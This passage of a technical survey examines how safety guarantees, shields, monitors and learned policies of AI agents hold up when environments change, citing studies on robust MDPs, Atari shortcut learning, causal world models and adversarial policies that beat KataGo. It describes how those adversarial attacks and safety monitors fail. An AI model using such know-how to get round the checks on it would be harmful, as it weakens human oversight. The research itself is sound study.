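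*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found through code review and testing, in three software systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems coordinate data across several computers and are not AI agents. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, but none was in the protocols that the developers had verified. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on assumptions about components such as the operating system. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

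This is evidence of both the value and the limits of proof, since the proofs appear to have eliminated the kind of error they addressed. The study also found coverage failures without any change in the environment, because some assumptions had been false from the start.

### How a guarantee weakens as the model's error grows

If a model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the guarantee weakens by at most a known amount. Let d be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution of next states and the real one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of next states. For example, if the model gives a wheel a 1% chance of slipping and the real chance is 2%, the distance is 0.01.

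Two distributions at distance d have at least 1 − d of their probability in common. It is therefore possible to run the model and the real process side by side so that, at each step, they move to the same state with probability at least 1 − d. The probability that they have stayed together for H steps is at least (1 − d)^H. An unsafe event can occur in reality but not in the model only if they have separated, so the probability of an unsafe event within H steps rises by at most

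1 − (1 − d)^H ≤ H·d.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the step this depends on, that at least (1 − d)^t of the probability still overlaps after t steps. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) proves the corresponding limit for whole sequences of events and shows that no smaller limit holds in general.

With d = 0.01, the extra risk is at most 9.6% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. The simpler limit H·d gives 10% and 100%. Under that simpler limit, keeping the extra risk below 1% over 1,000 steps requires a model accurate to within 0.00001 at every step.

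Some models do reach such accuracy. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) compares a real padlock with an ideal one that nobody can break. For the first 1,000 steps, the real padlock can be treated as unbreakable with an error of at most 1,001/99,001, or about 1%. The error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the guarantee is much weaker against someone with more time.

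The value of a policy, meaning its expected return, has a similar limit. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, every state's value lies between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Moving a share d of the probability from the best possible next state to the worst therefore changes the value by at most γ·d·Rmax/(1 − γ). The model can make the same error at every later step, each time with a further factor of γ. Adding up the series gives the result that researchers call the simulation lemma:

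|V_real − V_model| ≤ γ·d·Rmax/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, d = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the right-hand side is 99, while the highest possible value is 100. An error of one percentage point per step is enough to make this guarantee almost uninformative.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is too pessimistic, because it counts some of the misplaced probability more than once. Their own limit is

Rmax/(1 − γ) − Rmax/(1 − γ(1 − d)),

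which gives 49.7 for the same numbers. No general limit can be lower, because a simple example reaches it. Imagine a machine that earns 1 at every step forever in the model, but in reality has a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. Its value is 100 in the model and 50.3 in reality. If an agent instead computes the best policy for the inaccurate model and uses it in the real environment, its loss compared with the truly best policy can be up to twice the limit, which is almost everything.

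These results help with small errors, but many novelties cause large ones. Locking D1 changes the probability of reaching R2 from 1 to 0, so d = 1 and both limits allow a nearly total loss. This is true even for a robot that never uses D1, because d is the worst error anywhere in the model. A finer limit, as in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), weights each error by how often the robot encounters it when following its policy. Under this limit, the lock adds nothing to the possible loss for a robot that never goes near the door.

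In the same work, when engineers estimate a model's error from data, the guarantee includes a factor κ, chosen so that the policy visits no situation more than κ times as often as it appears in the data. If the policy reaches a situation that is missing from the data, no finite κ is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. Nobody has data from a novelty before it happens, so d is unknown in the cases where it matters most.

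These limits all describe the worst case. A large model error removes the guarantee, but the agent may still do well, as the CartPole agent did when the strength of its pushes changed.

### Safety margins and robust models

A margin of safety is the most familiar response to an uncertain model. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) explains that designers of safety-critical systems usually list the known hazards, put a margin around each one and optimise the controller within the remaining space. These systems are "robust yet fragile" because they withstand the listed hazards but are vulnerable to new ones. Optimisation makes this worse by pushing designs towards the edge of the permitted region. In Scenario Zero, a planner that minimises fuel would fly at exactly 52 km if that were the shortest permitted route, because staying further away has no benefit in its model.

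Enlarging the margin to 67 km would protect the jet at all three levels of difficulty with a probability of at least 99%, but the jet might no longer get close enough to attack the store. The margin also protects against only one kind of change. If the launcher becomes mobile, staying 67 km from its old position does not protect the jet.

Robust Markov decision processes extend the idea of a margin from distances to probabilities. Instead of one transition model p, engineers specify a set U of possible models, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

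max over π of [min over p in U of V(π, p)].

The minimum represents an imaginary opponent, called nature, that picks the least favourable model. If the real transition probabilities are in U, the agent's true value is at least as high as the calculated value.

How much the robot gives up for this protection depends on the shape of U. Suppose a second door, D2, also connects R1 and R2, and a caretaker always locks exactly one of the two. A robot that tries the other door after a failure is certain to deliver the box. However, most algorithms need U to be rectangular. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that, in the strictest version of this requirement, the probabilities for each state and action vary independently of all the others. U then includes the case where both doors are locked, so delivery is no longer guaranteed, even though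 the caretaker never locks both.

Without rectangularity, engineers could describe the caretaker correctly, but the calculation would be much harder. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give a new proof that solving robust problems without it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. As a compromise, researchers have studied special kinds of non-rectangular set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, covers several, including "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many deviations nature can make.

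Whatever its shape, U is a model, and a guarantee based on it holds only if U covers the environment the robot actually faces. If U allows D1 to open on 95% to 99% of attempts, it does not cover a permanently locked D1. Expanding U to include the case where every door is locked would restore coverage, but then no policy could guarantee that the robot delivers anything.

### Shields that block unsafe actions

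A shield is a component that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that fails a safety test based on a model. The train controller can serve as one. A policy trained for speed and comfort drives the train, and the shield overrides any acceleration that would leave too little room to stop. This lets engineers prove safety properties of an agent whose learned policy they cannot analyse, although the proof still depends on the shield's model.

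Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when that model becomes wrong. In one of their environments, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water rises and must be off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. The shield's model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. This was true during training, and an agent with a fixed shield that enforced both rules satisfied them in every run. In the test environment, high water and methane sometimes did occur together, so the rules required the pump to be on and off at the same time, and the agent's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

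A second version detected the violation and revised the rules, and its success rate was 1.00 both before and after the change. But Georgescu and colleagues measured success against the revised rules, which are weaker because they require pumping only when there is no methane. No agent could have satisfied the original rules when methane was present and water needed pumping. The revision also needed another assumption, that methane repeatedly clears for long enough to pump the water out.

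The other environment was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Fixed shields failed when the oxygen began to fall twice as fast below a certain level. Two trained agents without shields survived the same change in every run, but were so cautious that they scored only about 20 points, while the agent whose shield adapted scored 59. In the mine, agents trained by the same two methods had almost no success after the change. Caution learned in training can make an agent resilient, but these results don't justify relying on it.

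Several recent shields avoid a fixed model by estimating the uncertain quantities as the agent runs. Feng and colleagues extend their train example to one whose actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller requests and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield begins with cautious bounds on the two constants and allows more actions as measurements tighten those bounds. It never loosens a bound. This is sound while θ stays constant, but if the brakes deteriorate halfway through a journey, the old bound on θ may become false and the shield cannot correct it. Another of their examples handles a slope that varies along the track, because the proof includes a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

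*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) covers changes in gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia. Its shield infers the current dynamics from recent movements, predicts the result of each candidate action and requires a safety margin that grows with its recent prediction errors. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained with parameter values from 0.3 to 1.7 and were tested outside that range, with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with additional obstacles. Combined with a training method that discourages risky behaviour, the shield balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameter values.

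These results come with a modest guarantee. If a share δ of predictions are off by more than the allowance, the long-run rate of safety violations is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where ε reflects how often the shield fails to find a safe action. With the chosen δ of 2%, even the ideal ε of 0 gives a bound of 20 violations per 1,000 steps. Kwon and colleagues note that guaranteeing ε = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. They also warn of "false confidence" when people trust the guarantee outside its assumptions, for example under extreme dynamics that the shield's training data hardly covers.

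Brorholt and colleagues study a shield that learns transition probabilities while the agent trains. By default, it allows an action only if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%, under the worst probabilities consistent with the data. Their experiments show what this caution costs and how much depends on the number of steps:

- In a task with a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long, the agent without a shield earned 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. With the default shield, it earned 5.12 and had none. A shield that looked only 75 steps ahead made no difference at all, and accidents stayed at 40.1%.
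- In a task that rewards flying close to a gravity well, the default shield led to a reward of about 8 with accidents in 4% of episodes. A shield with the true probabilities allowed a reward of about 20 at a similar level of risk, so more than half of the achievable reward was the price of not knowing the model.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that looks a few steps ahead to choose among safe actions. They report that it was robust to differences between simulation and reality without further training. Their experiments used small grid worlds, where a model can plausibly include everything that matters to safety.

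These designs reduce what engineers have to know in advance, but each one still has a coverage premise.

| Shield | What may differ from the design | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* | Positions of obstacles | Obstacles do not move |
| Feng and colleagues | Strength of the brakes, slope of the track | The equations have the right form, and the stated limits are true |
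| Kwon and colleagues | Gravity, friction and similar quantities | Recent prediction errors are a good guide to the next one |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Probabilities of transitions | The list of possible transitions is complete, and the environment is static |
| Georgescu and colleagues | Logical rules about the environment | The shield's vocabulary can describe the change |

The shield of Brorholt and colleagues would fail at the locked door if its list of outcomes did not include "the robot stays in R1". The shield estimates probabilities only for listed transitions, so no amount of experience would add the missing one.

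### Monitors and fallbacks

An agent whose model cannot cover everything can still watch for signs that its assumptions have failed. Georgescu and colleagues include a monitor that compares events with the written assumptions and interrupts the agent's normal operation when one of them is false. In the mine, it reacts as soon as high water and methane occur together. Other systems switch to a fallback, such as a simple controller that brings a vehicle to a stop. Georgescu and colleagues trace shielding to a design of this kind, the simplex architecture, in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one.

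A monitor of this kind can check only assumptions that somebody has written down. The assumption that D1 would stay unlocked was never written into STRIPS, so there was nothing to check. Comparing predicted results with observed ones is more general. If the robot should be in R2 but is still in R1, the mismatch reveals a problem even if the agent has no concept of a lock. This method also raises false alarms, because predictions can fail by chance. When Chao and colleagues used this approach to detect the missile's longer range, the false-positive rate was 22% in their most realistic simulator and zero in a simpler one.

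Timing can be a more serious problem. A robot that bumps into a locked door loses a few seconds, but in Scenario Zero the first sign of a longer missile range may be the loss of a jet. A monitor could then save only the later aircraft. Dietterich proposes looking for near misses, which give a warning before any harm occurs, but points out that some are hard to recognise. In one example, an automated car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so the car keeps the required distance and a monitor that checks only distance detects nothing wrong. Recognising the near miss requires working out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put.

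The fallback also has to work in the changed environment, so it can't rely on the assumption that has just failed. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a helicopter in flight has to land. Ingenuity's navigation system lost track of the ground well before the impact, but a safe landing depended on accurate speed estimates from that same system.

### The qualification problem

In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy described the difficulty of establishing coverage as the qualification problem, using the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The plan works only if the boat has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, and they fit each other. However many such conditions someone lists, other people can always think of more. A guarantee's coverage premise is therefore never fully justified for an open environment, because no finite list of preconditions ensures that an action will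 succeed.

McCarthy's own response was to let a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply an obstacle. This lets an agent act without checking an endless list of possible obstacles, and it resembles the way people plan. It is a form of closed-world reasoning, and a new fact can overturn its conclusions, so they can't guarantee anything about obstacles the agent doesn't know about.

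A better defence of engineered guarantees is that a model can cover causes nobody has listed, as long as it covers their effects. Wet leaves, ice and worn brake pads all reduce a train's braking rate. A proof that assumes a low enough rate holds for all of them, and for any unforeseen cause that acts the same way. Likewise, the version of GOTHRU in which the robot may stay in place covers locks, jammed hinges and furniture in the doorway.

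Allowing for more possible effects works better for proving safety than for proving success. If engineers allow for the robot staying in R1, they can still prove that it never leaves the two rooms, but they can no longer prove that the box arrives. Even the safety proof may not hold in practice, because the list of effects may be incomplete. Assuming a low braking rate does not protect a train if its speedometer is wrong, and allowing for a locked door does not help if somebody carries the robot to a third room.

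## What a learned model carries over to a changed environment

No one can read a trained network to find out which features of the environment its behaviour depends on, the way engineers can read the STRIPS operators and see that they leave out locks. Training adjusts the network towards whatever earns reward, so the network may come to depend on features that accompany success without contributing to it.

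Suppose a yellow cart stands next to the box in every episode of the fetching robot's training. One policy drives to the box and another drives to the cart. Both push the same box and collect the same reward, so training favours neither. If the cart stands somewhere else in a share q of episodes, the policy that drives to the cart fails in those episodes. Its success rate falls to 1 − q, while the other policy's stays at 1. As long as q is 0, no amount of extra training reveals the difference. Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for reliance on a feature like the cart.

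### Atari agents on easier games

In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned to use the opponent's paddle as this guide. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, did not expose the shortcut because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that tracked the ball properly.

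In one variation of the game, the opponent stands still whenever the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a person, but an agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, typically won the original game by 18 points and lost the changed one by 15.

Blüml and colleagues built more than 224 such variations of 33 Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory as it runs. They tested agents on 32 of these variations, covering 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, and most had trained for 200 million frames. Six of the agents saw only the screen pixels. Four of these six (DQN, C51, MDQN and i-DQN) estimate the return from each possible action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust a policy directly.

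The study used two scores. The first compares an agent's score A with those of an expert human, H, and a player that acts at random, R:

human-normalised score = (A − R) / |H − R|.

The second measures how much of the agent's advantage over random play survives the change:

performance change = [(A_changed − R_changed) − (A_original − R_original)] / |A_original − R_original|.

An agent that beats random play by 100 points in the original and by 40 in the variation has a performance change of −60%. An agent at −100% does no better than random play. Blüml and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the scores to limit the influence of outliers.

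The table shows raw scores for three of the agents before and after the change, and whether people scored higher or lower on the changed version.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | Higher |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | Higher |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | Higher |
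| Pong: the opponent sometimes stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | Higher |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | Higher |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | Lower |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The task is trivial when the traffic is stationary, yet the DQN agent never got across. IMPALA was the most resilient of the six agents and stayed above the expert human level on average, but even its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. In Pong, it was the weaker player in the original game but by far the stronger one after the change, which shows that a training score can be a poor guide to robustness. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method explains its resilience, but they did not isolate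 the cause.

About 130 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, though by less than any pixel-based agent's score.

This comparison favours people, because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the changed game, while the agents could not, and because they already knew about things like roads and traffic. Still, the human results show that most of the changes made the games easier for a player who can adapt, so greater difficulty cannot explain the agents' failures.

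Some of the drops in performance may have a cause other than a misleading feature. In Kangaroo, a player can earn points by punching monkeys or by reaching the young kangaroo at the top of the screen. The trained agents preferred punching, so removing the monkeys took away their source of points. They had learned a behaviour that the game rewarded, even if its designers cared more about the rescue. The Boxing result is harder to explain this way, because only a colour changed.

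Blüml and colleagues also tested agents with object-based inputs designed by people. One received a list of each object's position, size and type instead of the pixels. Recolouring had very little effect on these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. The best of them, SCoBots, chose actions with decision trees and lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games. A policy that never receives colours cannot depend on them, so an engineered component can remove that kind of shortcut entirely. But a list of objects in Pong still includes the opponent's paddle, and earlier work had found that agents with symbolic inputs also relied on it.

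### Superhuman Go programs

Greater skill does not necessarily remove such weaknesses. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, combines engineered and learned knowledge. It uses the exact rules of the game to search ahead, while a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The network learned from games the program played against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not inspect the network's weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo did not recognise as endangered. Training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against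 a version that searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% against one that examined ten million positions per move.

The attacker played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. Its method also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Because the rules and the board were unchanged, the fault lay in the learned evaluation of the position. An exact model of the rules didn't correct this fault, because the search used the same evaluation to judge which lines of play were promising.

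KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The other replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability.

| Defence | Games lost to attacks already known | Games lost to newly trained attackers |
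|---|---|---|
| Positions from the attack added to training | None to the original attack | 92%, for 8% of the computing power spent on the defence |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% with a moderate search; 42% to another attacker with a very deep one |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% with a moderate search | 78% with a very deep search |

Defending against a known attack was easy, but none of the defences held against new attacks, and most of the reliable new ones were variants of the same ring. A person who has learned to spot one variant can spot the others about as easily. The defended programs trained on many examples without learning what they had in common. The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never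 have to judge such rings correctly.

These attacks show that a program can achieve superhuman results in training and still badly misjudge some legal positions. Like other adversarial inputs, they are weak evidence about how the program handles changes that weren't designed to defeat it.

### Training on many environments

Varying the training environment can break the link between a feature and success before the agent is deployed. If the yellow cart stands away from the box in 10% of training episodes, a policy that follows the cart loses 10% of the reward, so training favours the policy that goes to the box.

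Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested an approach that robotics researchers call domain randomization. They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look like one more variation. The network then located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to pick them out of clutter.

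*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes an observation o(x, e) as a function of relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average error over random draws of both. If the right answer y does not depend on e, this favours predictions that do not depend on e either.

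A policy can safely ignore a property of the environment only if that property is irrelevant to the task. A walking robot should place its feet differently on ice and on gravel, so a policy that ignores friction has to compromise between them. Instead, a policy can infer the current conditions while acting. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) did this for a four-legged robot in *RMA* by combining a base policy with an adaptation module that estimates the conditions from the robot's recent movements. They trained both parts in simulation. The robot then walked over rocks, sand, stairs and slippery ground without further training, adapting to the conditions while its parameters stayed the same.

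Domain randomization assumes that the simulator's random variations cover what happens in reality. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers first build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it to achieve this coverage.

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) provide some of the strongest recent evidence for training on varied environments. They trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels, and varied properties such as mass and motor strength far more than usual. The policy receives no description of the body it controls, so it has to infer this from a memory of up to about 18 seconds, which can include earlier falls. Training maximises the total reward over several attempts with the same body, so the policy benefits from using information from failed attempts.

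Liu, Pathak and Agarwal tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. They scored it from 0 to 1 by the distance covered towards a goal.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Specialists, each trained on the robot in question | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer without practice | 0.96 |
| Similar network with a short memory, given the robot's exact dimensions | 0.78 |
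| Recurrent network trained in the same way as LocoFormer | 0.37 |

On these robots, a long memory helped more than an accurate description of the body. The type of network also mattered, since the recurrent network had the same varied training but did badly.

Tests on real robots went further from the training data. When the experimenters locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. No robot in the training data had three legs. After they cut off the lower legs, the robot stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before moving forwards with large swings of the thigh. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. These were demonstrations rather than trials with success rates, but they suggest that trained policies can do more than replay what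 worked in training.

Other work also suggests that varied training helps a model handle new conditions. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained one policy on 50 legged robots and up to 10 million variations of their bodies, and it controlled real robots that were absent from its training. Varied training may not be the only way to achieve this. The network in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) trained in only a few situations, without sensor noise, and still worked with unfamiliar dynamics and noisy sensors. Its designers attribute this to how it divides up information about the robot's body and randomly drops parts of that information during training.

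Walking suits this approach unusually well because simulators can generate endless bodies and surfaces, and a simulated fall does no damage. Training LocoFormer still took 500 times as much computing power as training a specialist policy, and people had to design the space of possible robots by hand. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal expect that design step to be difficult in other fields.

Results are less encouraging for learned transition models used for planning. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that planning success dropped sharply for most such models even under mild visual changes. The models tolerated a few distracting objects, but their performance deteriorated quickly with more. Prediction errors grew as conditions moved away from the training data, but in one block-pushing task the errors in successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Monitoring prediction error might therefore show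 that something has changed, but not whether the plan will still work.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that under certain assumptions, a policy that copes with many changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, not only what worked in training. A causal model represents what causes what, so it can predict the results of outside interference.

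Suppose an agent has to predict each morning whether door D1 is locked, and the door is more often locked when the caretaker is on duty. The caretaker may be locking it, or the caretaker's shifts and the lock may both depend on the day of the week, with the caretaker off duty and the door unlocked at weekends. Past records could look the same in both cases. But if the manager orders the caretaker to work at weekends, the door will be locked more often only in the first case. To predict well both before and after the order, the agent needs to know which case it is in.

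Formally, a causal Bayesian network draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and gives every variable a probability that depends only on its direct causes:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | causes of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | causes of vₙ).

An intervention on one variable replaces that variable's factor and leaves the others alone. The theorem has the following premises:

1. **Fixed variables.** A finite set of variables describes the environment, each with finitely many values, and the set includes every common cause.
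2. **No influence on the environment.** The agent's decision affects its reward but not the variables that the reward depends on. Predicting whether a door is locked meets this condition, and walking through the door does not.
3. **Changes matter.** No single policy is best under every distribution of the variables.
4. **A rich set of shifts.** The agent faces every local intervention on every variable, and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it.
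5. **Low regret.** After each shift, the agent's expected reward is within δ of the best possible.
6. **Known shifts.** The agent receives a description σ of the shift, so its policy is π(d | observations, σ), where d is its decision.

If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the full causal model of everything that affects its reward, except in a vanishingly small set of finely balanced environments. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model. The errors in this model grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit some weak causal links.

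The proof recovers probabilities from the point at which the agent's prediction changes. Suppose the manager orders the caretaker to be on duty, and D1 is then locked on 80% of mornings. The agent earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, so it predicts "locked". If somebody unlocks the door on a randomly chosen share q of mornings, the probability that it is locked falls to 0.8(1 − q). The best prediction switches to "unlocked" when this drops below 0.5, at q = 0.375. An observer who sees only that the agent switches at 0.375 can calculate the original probability as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Repeating this with the caretaker off duty gives the probability for that case, and the difference between the two is the caretaker's effect on the door.

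An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch too early or too late, anywhere between q = 0.3625 and q = 0.3875, so the observer would infer a probability between 0.784 and 0.816. In this sense, a nearly optimal agent must have a nearly correct causal model.

The theorem's main conclusion also holds when an agent isn't told what has changed, even though the sixth premise seems to assume away this hardest part of novelty. Nobody announces, for example, that a door has been locked. Richens and Everitt point out that coping with a known shift is easier than coping with an unknown one, since an agent can always ignore the description of the shift. An agent must therefore have learned at least as much for the harder task as for the easier one.

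Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after a shift, but only if the agent knows about the shift. This condition matters much more here than in their converse result, because an agent with a perfect causal model of the building still has to detect that something has changed and diagnose what. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses this by having the agent maintain probabilities over both the possible shifts and the possible states, and update them as it acts. The agent then doesn't need to be told about the shift, but it does need a set of possible shifts to choose from.

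Two other premises limit how far the theorem applies. One is that the agent's decision does not affect its environment, which excludes most agents in this field, because robots change their environment. Richens and Everitt expected that later proofs could drop this premise, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites an extension that does. The other premise, that the environment changes through interventions on a fixed set of variables, is harder to relax. Richens and Everitt note that a change in the set of variables is not naturally an intervention, so the theorem does not directly describe a building that gets a new kind of device for which the model has no variable.

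The theorem also does not imply that training will produce such a model. If two causal explanations fit the training data equally well, no agent can learn from that data alone which is right. In the original Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle always move together, and the agent cannot move either independently to see which one matters.

The 2025 follow-up, *General agents contain world models*, concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. It covers agents whose actions do affect the environment, and it gives an explicit limit on how wrong the model recovered from the agent can be. If the agent can achieve goals made of up to n steps in sequence, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then the error in a transition probability P is at most

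√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a door that opens on 95% of attempts, with δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.046 when n is 51 and about 0.01 when n is 1,001. Long tasks therefore require an accurate model even if the agent often fails at them. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to have learned the transitions.

A very capable agent may still have learned nothing about a rare event. If a door jams once in 10,000 attempts, for example, the limit for n = 51 is about 0.002, or 21 times the true probability. The agent could then be unprepared for a change that makes the rare event common.

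The proof also assumes that the transition probabilities never change. The 2025 work compares the two theorems and concludes that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. The extra knowledge concerns causal relations between things that happen at the same moment, such as the caretaker's presence and the state of the door. The work also concludes that agents in environments too complex to model in advance will need to do some of their learning after deployment.

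### Changes that no training set covers

Both the training methods and the theorems rely on a range of changes that somebody has specified. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that this is a basic weakness of machine learning. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. The argument has four steps:

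1. Training optimises a policy for situations that researchers have collected or anticipated.
2. An open world keeps producing situations that differ in kind from these.
3. No theory implies that a neural network will respond sensibly far from its training data.
4. More training within the anticipated range therefore does not solve the problem, and it may make matters worse by removing precautions that never paid off in training.

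Spare fuel in an aircraft illustrates the last step. Its weight is a small waste on every anticipated flight, so a thorough optimiser would remove it, even though the fuel helps in many emergencies that nobody has listed. The third step can be illustrated by an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their size and thickness, and then finds an unfamiliar species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. Generalising from the data favours eating the mushroom, but leaving it alone is wiser.

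Lehman and colleagues apply the argument to policies that learn to adapt, which would include LocoFormer. Such a policy trains on a range of tasks that a researcher chose. Its best strategy is to identify the kind of task it faces and apply a solution it has already learned for that kind. Training does not reward the ability to solve new kinds of task. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) goes further and argues that statistical reasoning is unsuitable as the core of an AI system, because truly new events have no statistical relationship to what came before.

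Lehman and colleagues argue that some events cannot be conceived in advance. For example, nobody who lacked the idea of a wheel could have estimated the probability that someone would invent it. This is their reply to an objection, taken from the economist Milton Friedman, that people can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

That reply is convincing, but the argument shows only that training cannot guarantee good behaviour after a change of a new kind, not that the behaviour will be bad. An unforeseen cause can have familiar effects, just as an engineered safety proof can cover causes that nobody listed. LocoFormer never trained on sawn-off legs, but it had trained on many bodies in which the same motor command produced different movements. Whether varied training helps with a particular novelty depends on whether the novelty's effects resemble something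 the model met in training, which has to be tested by experiment.

As an alternative, Lehman and colleagues propose imitating evolution, an approach they call "diversify-and-filter". Evolution keeps producing different organisms, and unforeseen events eliminate those that cannot cope. As evidence that this works, they cite zebra mussels, which reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived there. But invasive species are the ones that survived, and a fair estimate would also count the species that arrived and died out. Filtering also protects a population rather than its individual members, so it does little for someone who owns a single underwater vehicle.

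Evolution also weakens the strongest version of the argument. Past environments shaped every organism, yet some organisms do well in new ones, so a process exposed only to past environments can produce robust agents. The dispute is then about which kinds of training have this effect. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines an open-ended system, roughly, as one that keeps creating Knightian uncertainty for an observer who is learning from it. Training inside such a system would keep presenting an agent with new kinds of situations instead of variations on a fixed list. Lehman and colleagues consider this promising, but in early 2025 they knew of no work that had used it to tackle unknown unknowns directly. They also acknowledged that the failures of current models keep changing and that scaling had proved extremely powerful.

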